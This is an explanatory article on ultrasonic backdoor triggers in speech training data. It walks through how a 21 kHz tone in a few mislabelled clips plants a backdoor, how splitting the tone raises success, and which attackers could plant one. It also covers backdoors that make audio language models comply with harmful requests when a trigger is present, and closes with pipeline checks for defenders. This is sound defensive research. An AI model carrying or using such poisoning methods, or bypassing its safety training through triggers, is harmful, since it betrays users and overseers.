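# Ultrasonic triggers hidden in speech training data: how they work, how to filter them out and how to find them

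## How sound above human hearing is recorded, and what a backdoor in training data is

An ultrasonic backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a speech model learns from training recordings containing a tone too high for people to hear. An attacker adds the tone to a small number of recordings and gives them a false label. A model trained on data that includes these recordings learns to give that label whenever the tone is present, whatever the speaker says.

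*Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) is the example that later papers on audio backdoors usually cite. The researchers used Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second clips in which people say single words. In one set of runs, on the thirty-word version, they added a pure tone of 21 kHz (21,000 cycles per second) to 80 training clips and changed each clip's label to "on". A person who plays one of these clips hears only the spoken word, such as "left" or "seven". The trained model recognises ordinary words about as well as one trained without the altered clips, but tends to output "on" when the tone is present.

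At high volume, Koffas and colleagues could hear a faint click at the start of the otherwise inaudible tone. Any tone that starts abruptly should produce such a click, because the jump spreads a little energy over lower frequencies.

### What people can hear

The textbook upper limit of human hearing is 20 kHz, which flatters most adults. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2021), in *Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups*, tested both ears of 162 people with normal hearing at conventional frequencies. The share of ears that responded at all falls off quickly with age:

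| Age | 16 kHz | 18 kHz | 20 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 100% | 78.3% | 52.2% |
| 31–40 | 64.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| 41–50 | 38.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 51–60 | 30.8% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 61–70 | 16.1% | 0% | 0% |

The groups are small (23 people in the youngest) and come from a single hospital, so the exact percentages matter less than the slope.

Whether people can hear a high-frequency tone also depends on its loudness. According to Weichenberger, Bug and colleagues (2022), in *Air-conducted ultrasound below the hearing threshold elicits functional changes*, experimenters have measured hearing thresholds at frequencies up to 28 kHz by making the sound strong enough, and the threshold at 20 kHz is usually above 85 decibels, far louder than conversation. Practically no reviewer could therefore hear a weak 21 kHz tone in a clip played at a comfortable volume. "Ultrasonic" usually means above about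 20 kHz, though Weichenberger and colleagues report that researchers increasingly prefer to start at 17.8 kHz. The band from 18 to 20 kHz is best treated separately as near-ultrasonic, because a 25-year-old reviewer may well notice a strong tone there, while a 45-year-old almost certainly won't.

### Sampling, and how a high tone turns into a low one

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements taken at regular intervals. The number of measurements per second is the sampling rate. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that a wave needs at least two samples per cycle, one for its high part and one for its low part. The highest frequency a recording can represent, called the Nyquist limit, is therefore half its sampling rate. Audio sampled at 44.1 kHz, the rate of a music CD, can represent frequencies up to 22.05 kHz, including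 a 21 kHz tone. Audio sampled at 16 kHz, which Jurafsky and Martin give as a common rate for microphone speech, can represent frequencies only up to 8 kHz. The range from 0 to 8 kHz is the speech band.

If a tone above the limit is not filtered out before a device samples it, it appears in the recording as a lower, false frequency, an effect called aliasing. Sample number n of a tone with frequency f, taken at rate s, has the value cos(2πfn/s). Subtracting any whole multiple of s from f changes the angle by a whole number of turns, which leaves the value the same. A cosine also has the same value for an angle and for its negative. The samples are therefore the same for f, f − s and s − f, and playback produces the lowest of the candidate frequencies. Without a filter, a tone f sampled at rate s thus appears at a frequency equal to its distance from the nearest multiple of s, where zero counts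 as a multiple.

For a 21 kHz tone at a 16 kHz sampling rate, the nearest multiple is 16 kHz and the distance is 5 kHz. At 44.1 kHz the nearest multiple is zero, and the tone stays where it is. The same arithmetic for other common rates:

| Sampling rate | Nyquist limit | Where an unfiltered 21 kHz tone appears |
|---|---|---|
| 48 kHz | 24 kHz | 21 kHz (true) |
| 44.1 kHz | 22.05 kHz | 21 kHz (true) |
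| 32 kHz | 16 kHz | 11 kHz (false) |
| 22.05 kHz | 11.025 kHz | 1.05 kHz (false) |
| 16 kHz | 8 kHz | 5 kHz (false) |
| 8 kHz | 4 kHz | 3 kHz (false) |

The rule applies both to a microphone's converter and to a program that lowers an existing file's sample rate by discarding samples. Well-made converters and programs apply a low-pass filter first, which removes most of the tone before it can fold down. With or without the filter, a file sampled at 16 kHz cannot contain a 21 kHz tone. Whatever remains of the tone appears at 5 kHz, where people hear it easily unless it is very faint.

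The original Speech Commands clips have a 16 kHz sampling rate, so Koffas and colleagues first had to convert the whole collection to 44.1 kHz. Converting to a higher rate adds no new sound, so apart from any traces the conversion left, the clips were empty between 8 and 22 kHz until they added the tone. This makes the example a fairly easy one for the model. They concede that 44.1 kHz is not a typical rate for speech recognition, but point out that popular public transcription services accept it.

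### What reaches the model

Few speech models of the kind in this example work on raw samples. Software first converts the waveform into a more compact form, and the model can learn an ultrasonic tone only if the conversion preserves it.

The software first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames. Koffas and colleagues used 25-millisecond frames starting every 10 milliseconds, the same values as in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration. At 44.1 kHz, one frame holds 1,103 samples. A Fourier transform then measures the energy in each frame at each frequency, in steps of roughly 40 Hz, up to the Nyquist limit. These results are placed side by side in time order to form a spectrogram, a picture with time running across, frequency running upwards and darker shades showing more energy. A steady 21 kHz tone is visible as a thin horizontal line near the top edge.

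Next, the software pools the energies into a few dozen wider bands. It spaces them by the mel scale, a measure of pitch on which equal steps sound equally far apart to a listener. Jurafsky and Martin give the conversion from a frequency f in hertz as

mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700).

The logarithm makes the bands narrow at low frequencies, where people hear finer differences in pitch, and wide at high ones. Koffas and colleagues used 40 mel bands. If those bands run from zero to 22.05 kHz in equal mel steps, then by this formula 11 of the 40 are centred above 8 kHz, and the 21 kHz tone falls only in the top band, which runs from about 18.5 kHz to 22.05 kHz. Although the scale imitates human pitch perception, the bands continue above the range of human hearing unless an engineer sets a maximum frequency.

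The software then takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, which helps a weak trigger a good deal. A logarithm turns ratios into differences, so a weak tone that multiplies the energy of a nearly empty band by a thousand raises the band's log value as much as a thousandfold increase would in a band full of speech. Many systems feed these log mel values directly to the model, typically 80 or 128 per frame.

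Others, including Koffas and colleagues, then compute MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients). The software treats the row of log band energies as a small waveform and applies a second Fourier-type transform to it. The classic method keeps the first 12 results, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum and so the position of the speaker's mouth and tongue. It then adds the frame's total energy and measures of how all 13 values change over time. Because each coefficient is a weighted sum over all the bands, a jump in the top band changes the whole set, and a person who inspects the numbers will no longer find the tone in any one place.

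### The vocabulary of backdoors, with counts

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor as a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's output when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Its introductory example is a sticker that makes an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Other researchers have used birdsong, footsteps and background noise as audio triggers. An ultrasonic tone differs from these mainly in that nobody notices it.

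The target label is the output the attacker wants, which is "on" in the opening example. A poisoned recording is a training recording with the trigger added and, usually, its label changed. *SpeechGuard* (2026), a paper on defending speech recognition models, describes this formally. The attacker takes a clean recording x, inserts the trigger with a function G, and adds the pair (G(x), t) to the training set, where t is the target label.

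Koffas and colleagues kept about 37,300 clips from their thirty-word dataset for training, after setting others aside for validation and testing. Poisoning 80 of these clips gives a poisoning rate of 0.21%, or about one in 470. A listener can notice the changed label, because a clip in which someone says "left" is labelled "on". But a reviewer who checks the labels of 500 random clips will on average find one such clip, and may well take it for an ordinary labelling mistake.

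Two further rates describe the finished model. The first is the attack success rate. Suppose a tester adds the tone to 300 clips, ten for each of thirty words. If the model answers "on" for 285 of them, its attack success rate is 95%. Ten of the clips already said "on", so even a model with no backdoor would score about 3%. Figures computed over a whole test set, including those of Koffas and colleagues, contain this small baseline. Papers often shorten "attack success rate" to ASR, which in the same papers also stands for automatic speech recognition.

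Suppose the tester runs the same 300 clips without the tone and the model gets 264 right, a clean accuracy of 88%. If a model trained on unpoisoned data gets 267 right, or 89%, the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026), attack success rose with the share of training recordings that were poisoned, while accuracy on clean recordings fell sharply only once the poisoning was heavy. Poor accuracy may therefore reveal an attacker who poisons too much of the data. When only one recording in several hundred is poisoned, there is little reason to expect a visible drop, so good results on ordinary test clips are almost no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

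### How this differs from fooling a finished model

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly so that an already trained model gets it wrong. To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches the unmodified model for an existing weakness, generally using the model's internals or many trial queries. The resulting perturbation can look like arbitrary noise. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first chooses a pattern, which can be as simple as a single sine wave, and training then makes the model vulnerable to it.

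A backdoor is generally easier for a corpus maintainer to deal with than a perturbation against a finished model, which leaves no trace in the training data. A backdoor's trigger must appear in enough training recordings, tied to one label, for the model to learn it, and a model trained afresh without those recordings should not respond to it. The attacker must also get the trigger to the model again when it is in use, so a 21 kHz tone needs a device that records it and software that passes it on.

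### Who could plant a trigger

The attacker with the least power is a contributor to a crowdsourced corpus. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who uploads a few poisoned samples with altered labels to a public collection, and gives Mozilla's Common Voice as an example of an exposed project. This attacker controls only their own uploads, not the model's architecture, its training or what the maintainers do to the audio afterwards. Koffas and colleagues make the same assumptions and add that volunteers often validate the recordings as well as make them. If the maintainers convert all uploads to 16 kHz through a proper filter, the conversion removes an ultrasonic trigger before anyone trains on the audio.

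A data vendor, who sells or prepares a whole dataset, has more control than a contributor. The vendor can alter any recording or label and choose the sampling rate and file format. Koffas and colleagues state that where the audio has a sampling rate below 42 kHz, their attack works only for an adversary who can modify the entire training set. A vendor, unlike a contributor, could do this by converting a 16 kHz corpus to 44.1 kHz, much as the researchers did, and delivering it with the tone inside. The buyer still trains the model, and can inspect, filter or resample every file first.

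An outside training service, or one dishonest employee there, can change nearly everything. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, the customer chooses the architecture and supplies the recordings and labels. The insider has access to both the data and the optimisation, and trains the model to respond to the trigger. The customer then tests the finished model on held-out clips. Those clips contain no tone, so the test measures clean accuracy and the model passes. Krčo and colleagues add compromised model providers and later rounds of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data), where the attacker works directly on the weights. A clean corpus does not protect against such attackers, because the poisoned recordings do not have to be in the customer's copy.

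## What ultrasonic triggers did to the speech models trained on them

The main evidence that a speech model can learn an ultrasonic backdoor is still the 21 kHz experiment by Koffas and colleagues. When 200 training clips contained the tone, two of their three networks output the attacker's chosen word almost every time the tone was present. With longer tones, even 20 clips produced a high success rate. The third network has a different design and was harder to poison. Several later papers report similar success with "ultrasonic" attacks, but in at least one the tone was probably audible.

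### The 21 kHz experiment

Koffas and colleagues used two versions of Speech Commands, both without clips shorter than a second. The smaller has ten words and 21,312 clips, and the larger has thirty words and 58,252 clips. After they set clips aside for validation and testing, about 13,600 and 37,300 remained for training, respectively. The target label was "off" in the ten-word version and "on" in the thirty-word version.

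Two of the networks are convolutional. They slide small learned filters over the grid of MFCC values to detect local patterns wherever they occur. The small one has about 285,000 parameters and the large one almost 6 million. The third is an LSTM (long short-term memory network) with about 181,000 parameters. It processes the frames in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. An attention layer then weights each frame, so a few informative frames can determine the output.

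Koffas and colleagues varied the number of poisoned clips, the length of the tone (from 20 milliseconds to the full second) and its position at the beginning, middle or end of the clip. They also cut the tone into five equal pieces and spread them across the clip. They repeated each experiment 15 times because training starts from random values, which makes results differ from run to run.

The researchers began with a hard case, a single 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the clip. With 200 poisoned clips (1.5% of the ten-word training data and 0.54% of the thirty-word data) or more, the attack success rate on both convolutional networks was close to its maximum. Success rates that high would have hidden differences between tones, so the researchers compared the tones using 20 to 80 poisoned clips, at most 0.59% of the ten-word data.

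Tones of 250 milliseconds or more worked well with only 20 poisoned clips. Tones of 80 milliseconds or less worked poorly with 20 clips but much better with 80. Between those two lengths, the success rate rose roughly linearly with the length of the tone until it neared its maximum. The large network learned the backdoor more easily than the small one, which Koffas and colleagues attributed to the large network's greater depth.

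An attacker has little reason to choose a short tone if nobody can hear a long one, so the case to plan for is a tone that runs through the whole clip but appears in very few clips. Twenty poisoned clips among 37,300 is about one in 1,900. A reviewer who checks the labels of 500 random clips has roughly a 24% chance of encountering a poisoned one.

### Why splitting the tone helps

Cutting a short tone into five pieces made it considerably more effective on the small convolutional network and on the LSTM. On the large network, cutting helped only when the tone lasted 20 milliseconds in total. Koffas and colleagues attribute this to the number of frames that contain part of the tone, and their frame settings support this explanation.

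With 25-millisecond frames starting every 10 milliseconds, a tone of d milliseconds overlaps (d + 25)/10 frames on average. Five pieces of d/5 milliseconds each, placed well apart, overlap 5 × (d/5 + 25)/10 = (d + 125)/10 frames. Splitting thus adds ten frames whatever the total length, out of about a hundred in the clip:

| Total length of tone | Frames with some tone, one piece | Frames with some tone, five pieces |
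|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 80 ms | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| 250 ms | 27.5 | 37.5 |

The number of frames more than triples at 20 milliseconds but grows by only about a third at 250 milliseconds. Many of the extra frames contain very little of the tone, but the logarithm in the feature calculation keeps it visible if the band is otherwise empty.

The position of a long tone made no difference. With short tones, the small network did worst when the tone was in the middle of the clip, where the word usually is. The tone and the speech share no frequencies in these clips, so they can interfere only in the features. Each MFCC mixes all the bands, so a frame with a vowel and the tone has different MFCCs from a frame with silence and the tone. A short tone worked slightly better at the beginning for the large network and best at the end for the LSTM.

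### The network with an attention layer

The LSTM was the most resistant to the attack. Koffas and colleagues trained it with up to 160 poisoned clips in the main comparison, twice as many as the convolutional networks, and the attack still succeeded less often. They also looked at the attention weights for clips with a 20-millisecond tone in the middle. In a model trained with 200 poisoned clips, the weights did not distinguish the frames that contained the tone.

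They conclude that the attention layer makes a network more robust to this attack. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the layer's effect, because the LSTM also processes time differently from the other two networks, and they did not train an LSTM without attention for comparison. Longer tones and split tones also raised the success rate on the LSTM, so a buyer of speech data can't rely on an attention layer for protection.

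### Accuracy on ordinary speech

Koffas and colleagues compared clean accuracy with and without poisoning. Each figure for poisoned models averages over all the tones they tried with that number of clips, and the ± values show the spread. For the convolutional networks the percentages were:

| Network, words | No poisoning | 20 clips | 40 clips | 60 clips | 80 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 10 | 90.13 ± 0.53 | 90.22 ± 0.13 | 90.19 ± 0.09 | 90.16 ± 0.11 | 90.14 ± 0.09 |
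| Small, 30 | 87.58 ± 0.45 | 87.52 ± 0.11 | 87.46 ± 0.16 | 87.49 ± 0.08 | 87.47 ± 0.12 |
| Large, 10 | 95.71 ± 0.42 | 95.82 ± 0.12 | 95.82 ± 0.14 | 95.85 ± 0.13 | 95.85 ± 0.11 |
| Large, 30 | 95.14 ± 0.54 | 94.82 ± 1.53 | 94.61 ± 2.61 | 94.24 ± 2.29 | 93.52 ± 3.62 |

And for the LSTM:

| Words | No poisoning | 40 clips | 80 clips | 120 clips | 160 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.27 ± 1.22 | 91.09 ± 0.35 | 91.13 ± 0.29 | 90.97 ± 0.46 | 90.72 ± 0.36 |
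| 30 | 91.45 ± 0.75 | 91.76 ± 0.20 | 91.63 ± 0.21 | 91.59 ± 0.24 | 91.77 ± 0.24 |

Most of these changes are smaller than the spread among the unpoisoned models. The change for the small convolutional network never exceeded 0.12 percentage points. With ten words, both convolutional networks did slightly better after poisoning. Koffas and colleagues suggest that the altered clips may have kept the networks from fitting the training data too closely, but they consider the differences too small to confirm this.

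The large network trained on thirty words is the exception. Its average accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points, from 95.14% to 93.52%, and the spread grew to 3.6. Hardly any model can have scored far above 95%, so a spread that wide suggests most poisoned models lost very little accuracy and a few lost a lot. Koffas and colleagues attribute the fall to the harder task but do not discuss the spread. Someone who trained the large network several times on the same corpus might notice an occasional bad run, but bad runs have many ordinary causes.

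### Why so few clips are enough

A pure tone in an empty band is close to the easiest pattern a network could learn. Koffas and colleagues do not make this argument, and the analysis of their settings below is not from their paper. It assumes that the 40 mel bands cover 0 to 22.05 kHz and that the software used the mel formula given earlier.

A 21 kHz tone then falls only in the top band, which starts at 18.5 kHz, because the next band down ends at 20.2 kHz. These limits follow from the 42 edge points, equally spaced on the mel scale, that forty overlapping triangular bands need. Some software uses a slightly different version of the mel scale, which moves the start of the top band to about 18.0 kHz, but the tone still falls only in that band.

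Ten of the forty bands lie entirely above 8 kHz. Because the speech came from files sampled at 16 kHz, those bands are practically empty in every frame of an unpoisoned clip.

The MFCC step turns the tone into a fixed pattern. With L₁ to L₄₀ as the log energies of the bands, coefficient number n is, apart from a scaling factor,

cₙ = Σ Lₖ cos(πn(k − ½)/40), summed over k from 1 to 40.

If the tone raises L₄₀ by an amount D, then cₙ changes by D cos(39.5πn/40), which equals (−1)ⁿ D cos(πn/80). For the first twelve coefficients, cos(πn/80) lies between 0.89 and 1, so the tone lowers the odd-numbered ones and raises the even-numbered ones by nearly the same amount. If the tone multiplies the energy in the top band by 10,000, D is 9.2 (the natural logarithm of 10,000), so the first coefficient falls by 9.2 and the twelfth rises by 8.2.

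A tone that lasts for a whole frame adds almost the same zigzag to the frame's coefficients, whatever the word. No clean clip has energy in that band, so none in the training data pairs the zigzag with a different label. It therefore isn't surprising that a few dozen examples are enough for a model to learn the link between the zigzag and the target label.

The attack might work less well on speech recorded at 44.1 or 48 kHz from the start, because the top band of such recordings contains microphone noise and some of the hiss of consonants such as "s". If a frame with an "s" has 100 times the top-band energy of a quiet frame, a tone that raises the log energy of the quiet frame by 9.2 raises that of the "s" frame by only 4.6. The pattern would then vary from frame to frame, and natural sounds could occasionally resemble it faintly. The difference may be small, since speech has little energy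 near 20 kHz. Koffas and colleagues did not train on such recordings, so their results don't show how large the difference is. They also do not state how strong the tone was relative to the speech, so we don't know how weak a tone could still have worked. They tried only MFCCs as features, although they see no reason why the attack should fail with others.

### Playing the tone to a phone

The results above all come from adding the tone to audio files. Koffas and colleagues also tested whether a tone played in a room could set off the backdoor. They put the small convolutional network into a simple Android app that recognises ten words. The network's training data included 80 poisoned clips with a tone that lasted the full second. The app records one second at a time and shows any word the network gives a probability of at least 50%.

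The researchers played the tone from a laptop and from low-end home-cinema speakers, with the phone next to the source or 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time up to 1 metre from the speakers, but with the laptop it had a high success rate only when the phone was right beside it. The paper's closing list of findings gives the range as 1.5 metres, but its detailed results support 1 metre.

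These figures apply to a silent room. When someone spoke one of the other nine words while the tone was playing, the tone no longer set off the backdoor. Koffas and colleagues attribute this to the tone's level at the phone, which was lower than that of normal speech at every distance. They add that the attack succeeded more often when the person spoke softly or stood further from the phone. The training data may also have contributed, because the network had learned from speech with nothing above 8 kHz, while a phone that can record a 21 kHz tone also picks up whatever live speech contains between 8 and 22 kHz.

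Each test had only 15 runs, so a success rate just over 80% means 13 successes, and the true rate could be as low as about 60%. The paper does not report how often an unpoisoned network outputs "off" in a quiet room, even though a network whose only possible outputs are ten words cannot label the quiet as silence.

When played in the room, the tone could make the app report a command that nobody had given, but it could not reliably replace a spoken command. Koffas and colleagues expect an attacker with stronger equipment to do better. An attacker who can submit an audio file directly to a recognition service avoids the problem.

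In this test, the phone ran the poisoned model and received the triggers. Later descriptions can make the test sound more impressive than it was. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024), for example, says the triggers came from mobile phones within metres of the machine that ran the model.

### Whether later "ultrasonic" attacks were ultrasonic

Researchers usually compare a new attack or defence with older attacks, and the 21 kHz tone has become one of the standard comparisons under the name "Ultrasonic". Its success rates in these comparisons are high, but they are further evidence about ultrasonic triggers only if the tone was above 20 kHz and the files' sample rate was high enough to store it.

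The most informative case is in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes changes in speaking rhythm as a trigger and uses the ultrasonic tone for comparison. The paper tests the tone on two releases of Speech Commands, whose sampling rate it gives as 16 kHz, and on two collections of emotional speech. It doesn't mention the tone's frequency or any conversion to a higher sampling rate. The tone's success rate was 92.6% to 96.4% on Speech Commands with 400 to 600 poisoned clips, and 94.8% to 97.8% on the emotional speech with 300 to 400.

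A file sampled at 16 kHz cannot contain a 21 kHz tone. The researchers may have converted the files to a higher sampling rate first, as Koffas and colleagues did, without reporting it. They may have chosen a lower frequency. Or they may have computed a 21 kHz sine wave directly at 16,000 samples per second, which aliasing would turn into an audible 5 kHz tone. They can't have carefully converted the files back to 16 kHz, because that would have removed the tone and the attack would have failed.

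Yao and colleagues' quality measurements suggest that the tone was audible. It appears to have lowered PESQ, a standard score for perceived speech quality, from 2.43 to 1.54. A speech recogniser made errors on 10.5% of the words in clips with the tone and none in clips without it. PESQ ignores anything above 8 kHz, and speech recognisers commonly do too, so a tone that affects both this much almost certainly lies in the speech band. Yao and colleagues also count ultrasonic sounds among the triggers to which the human ear is quite sensitive, which would be an odd description of a real 21 kHz tone.

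If the tone did lie in the speech band, the speech there would have interfered with it. That would fit two other differences from the original experiment. The attack needed several hundred clips to approach its best result, and it lowered clean accuracy by between 1.2 and 3.0 percentage points. The networks and the training schedule also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The same question arises for *STEP*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a method for detecting triggered inputs. They list the attack as an inaudible high-frequency tone and report 100% success, with a loss of 0.99 percentage points in clean accuracy. Their recordings come from Speech Commands and LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, both sampled at 16 kHz. They give no tone frequency and mention no conversion. They poisoned 20% of the training data, almost a hundred times the share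 that Koffas and colleagues used in their thirty-word runs with 80 clips.

Wang and colleagues treat the ultrasonic attack separately from two sine-tone attacks, whose triggers they say are often perceptible to human listeners. One of these, a fixed sine tone, still worked when they played it through a loudspeaker in a meeting room. It succeeded in every trial on a speaker-recognition model and in 90% of trials on a model for spoken commands. The loudspeaker played the speech and the tone together in one recording, so the speech could not drown out the tone as a live speaker did in the phone experiment. They did not include the ultrasonic attack in the loudspeaker test.

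Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) give even less information about their tone, stating neither a sampling rate nor a frequency. If they followed the original recipe closely, it was ultrasonic. Their paper, *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, is about repairing models that already have a backdoor. To create the backdoors, they poisoned 10% of Speech Commands, with "up" as the target label, and they report attack success rates of 99.97% to 100% on three kinds of network.

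| Study | Sampling rate | Tone frequency | Poisoned recordings | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koffas and colleagues | 44.1 kHz, converted from 16 kHz | 21 kHz | 20 to 200 clips in most tests | close to 100% in the best settings |
| Yao and colleagues | 16 kHz for Speech Commands | not stated | 300 to 600 | 92.6% to 97.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | not stated | not stated | 10% of the data | 99.97% to 100% |
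| Wang and colleagues | 16 kHz | not stated | 20% of the data | 100% |

The LSTM trained by Zhou and colleagues did not resist the backdoor. It gave the target label for every clip with the tone, on both the ten-word and the thirty-word data. Whatever the tone's frequency was, an LSTM can learn this kind of backdoor when one recording in ten is poisoned. The heavily poisoned comparisons don't show whether it would also do so when only a fraction of a percent of the recordings are poisoned.

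Of these four studies, only the original documents a tone above 20 kHz in files with a high enough sampling rate to hold it. The other three are good evidence that speech models easily learn to respond to an added tone, but they are weak replications of an ultrasonic backdoor. Readers who find figures for ultrasonic backdoors elsewhere should check the sampling rate and tone frequency before relying on them.

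### Larger models

The networks in the 21 kHz experiment are tiny by current standards and recognize only ten or thirty words. Researchers have since used other triggers to poison much larger speech models.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, studied audio language models, which take in speech and can hold a conversation about it. Their backdoor concerns safety training. A poisoned model should refuse a harmful spoken request in the usual way but comply when the trigger is present. They applied triggers to 5% of the training data from their own set of harmful requests, and mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve the models' normal abilities. On the test portion of their set, the attack success rates were:

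| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking speed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Background noise | 82.0% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Accent | 34.3% | 40.7% | 78.2% |
| Volume | 6.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% |

The emotion trigger exceeded 90% on all three models when only 3% of the data contained it. For most triggers, the training loss (the error measure that engineers watch during training) changed in almost the same way as in an unpoisoned run. Results for the accent trigger differed most between models, which suggests that results for one audio language model don't reliably predict those for another.

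Volume hardly worked as a trigger. Its success rate stayed at or below 6.2% at every poisoning rate Lin and colleagues tried, although it reached 11.9% for Qwen2-Audio on AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests. They infer that the audio encoders, the parts that turn sound into something the language model can use, are not very sensitive to loudness. Wang and colleagues point out, in another context, that audio models routinely adjust every recording to a standard level before processing it. If these models do the same, that could explain the result, because the adjustment would remove the loudness trigger before the input reached the network. Any system that discards high frequencies at the start would likewise remove an ultrasonic tone.

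Unlike a word classifier, a transcription model outputs free text, which an attacker can exploit. Bartolini and colleagues did so with Whisper, a widely used transcription model trained on over half a million hours of speech. In their scenario, a robotics laboratory downloads a set of spoken instructions to adapt the model to its own equipment. Seven people recorded 100 instructions each. The researchers then added an environmental sound to some of the training recordings and a phrase of their choice to the matching transcripts. The model learned to write the phrase when a recording contained the sound, as though somebody had spoken it.

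They report that Whisper is highly vulnerable to this during fine-tuning. They used the smallest version, with 39 million parameters, because the larger ones need more powerful hardware. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about the largest version, which has more than a billion parameters.

Neither study included an ultrasonic trigger. Speed, emotion, accent and everyday noises all affect the speech band, which these models process in detail. Bartolini and colleagues sampled their recordings at 16 kHz to match Whisper's default, so their files could not have contained a 21 kHz tone. The two studies make it plausible that a large pretrained model could also learn such a tone from a small share of its fine-tuning data, if the tone reached the model, but they give no basis for estimating how often the attack would succeed.

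## Checking whether a corpus and its processing can carry an ultrasonic trigger

A planted ultrasonic tone reaches a model only if every later processing stage preserves it. One stage with a low enough frequency limit removes the tone, whatever the other stages do, so the check comes down to finding the stage with the lowest limit:

1. List every stage between upload and model input, including the recording page or app, the server's format conversion, the dataset loader and the feature calculation.
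2. Record each stage's sampling rate, its codec (the method that compresses the audio) and bitrate, and the program that changes the sampling rate.
3. Work out the highest frequency each stage can pass. The lowest of these values is the ceiling for the whole path.
4. Compare the ceiling with real files, because a file's stated sampling rate can exceed what the bandwidth of its contents requires.

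A stage's frequency limit is half its sampling rate, or the cutoff of its codec or feature calculation if that is lower. For example, a model that receives 48 kHz audio but computes mel bands only up to 8 kHz has a limit of 8 kHz. This assumes that any program that lowers the sampling rate first filters out frequencies above half the new rate.

A recording or processing stage can block a trigger only if it comes after the point where the attacker adds it. A volunteer's microphone that picks up nothing above 15 kHz doesn't protect against a data vendor who adds a tone to the finished files.

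### The sampling-rate condition

The 21 kHz tone used by Koffas and colleagues survives only if every stage has a sampling rate above 42 kHz. Their 44.1 kHz files can hold frequencies up to 22.05 kHz, only 1.05 kHz above the tone. If a corpus is sampled below 42 kHz, the attacker would have to alter the whole training set, and even that fails if the buyer's loader converts everything to 16 kHz.

A defender should use a sampling rate of 40 kHz as the threshold, since an attacker could choose a tone just above 20 kHz. Of the common rates, only 44.1 kHz, 48 kHz and higher ones exceed it. A 32 kHz stage removes everything above 16 kHz, so it also excludes the near-ultrasonic band. A reviewer might still miss a tone just below 16 kHz, which many middle-aged listeners would not hear.

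### One path, stage by stage

Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences that volunteers read and record in a web browser, shows why the list has to be specific. EveryVoice TTS's *Changing the Audio Format*, a set of notes on the project's code, describes a test session in which the browser ran at 48 kHz and sent the recording to the server in the Opus format. The server then converted it to the codec, file format and sampling rate in its settings.

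The sampling rate of the public Common Voice files is hard to establish. *Common Voice*, the paper that introduced the corpus, gives the format as 48 kHz MP3. According to a reply in *About the sample rate*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, the project switched new recordings to 32 kHz in 2020 to fix server problems. That reply is not an official specification, and the official datasheet, Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), gives the format as MP3 without stating a sampling rate.

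| Stage | Documented setting | Highest frequency it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recording in the browser | 48 kHz, Opus | 20 kHz |
| Conversion on the server | MP3, 48 kHz or 32 kHz | 24 kHz or 16 kHz, less any MP3 cutoff |
| Dataset loader | 48 kHz in the published example | 24 kHz |
| Whisper's input | 16 kHz | 8 kHz |

If the audio goes to Whisper, the frequency ceiling is 8 kHz regardless of the uncertainty about the MP3 files. For a 48 kHz model, the ceiling depends on the first two rows.

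The browser's limit is weak protection because the browser runs on the contributor's computer. The EveryVoice notes describe a modified copy of the software. Its recording page sent uncompressed audio, and the team's own server, whose settings were also changed, saved the result as a 96 kHz WAV file. Maintainers should therefore count only the stages they run themselves as protection.

### Lossy codecs as accidental limits

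Opus and MP3 are lossy codecs, which save space by discarding sound that listeners are unlikely to miss. High frequencies are among the first sounds they discard, so compression often narrows a recording's frequency range unintentionally.

Opus never encodes frequencies above 20 kHz. The standard, *Definition of the Opus Audio Codec* (Valin, Vos and Terriberry, 2012), defines five bandwidths, from 4 kHz for telephone-like speech to 20 kHz for the full band. A 21 kHz tone therefore does not survive conversion to Opus, although a 19 kHz tone may. The sample rate of the decoded file does not show which frequencies the encoder kept, because Opus always decodes to 48 kHz, even if the encoder kept only the lowest 4 kHz (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026, *YODAS v3*).

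MP3 has no such fixed limit, but its encoders usually apply one. According to the documentation of LAME, a widely used MP3 encoder, LAME and its commercial rivals automatically lower the sampling rate and apply a low-pass filter at low bitrates. In LAME's code, the default cutoff rises with the bitrate, from about 11 kHz at 64 kilobits per second to 17 kHz at 128 and 20.5 kHz at 320. These values depend on the version and settings, and users can override them.

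For Common Voice, the published file size gives a rough idea of how high the audio frequencies reach. The English part of release 25.0 takes up 87.84 GB for 3,766 hours, or a little over 50 kilobits per second. At that rate, an encoder with ordinary defaults would discard everything above a cutoff well below 20 kHz. This rate is an average, and a few clips may have been encoded with different settings, so the expected cutoff still needs to be checked in the files themselves.

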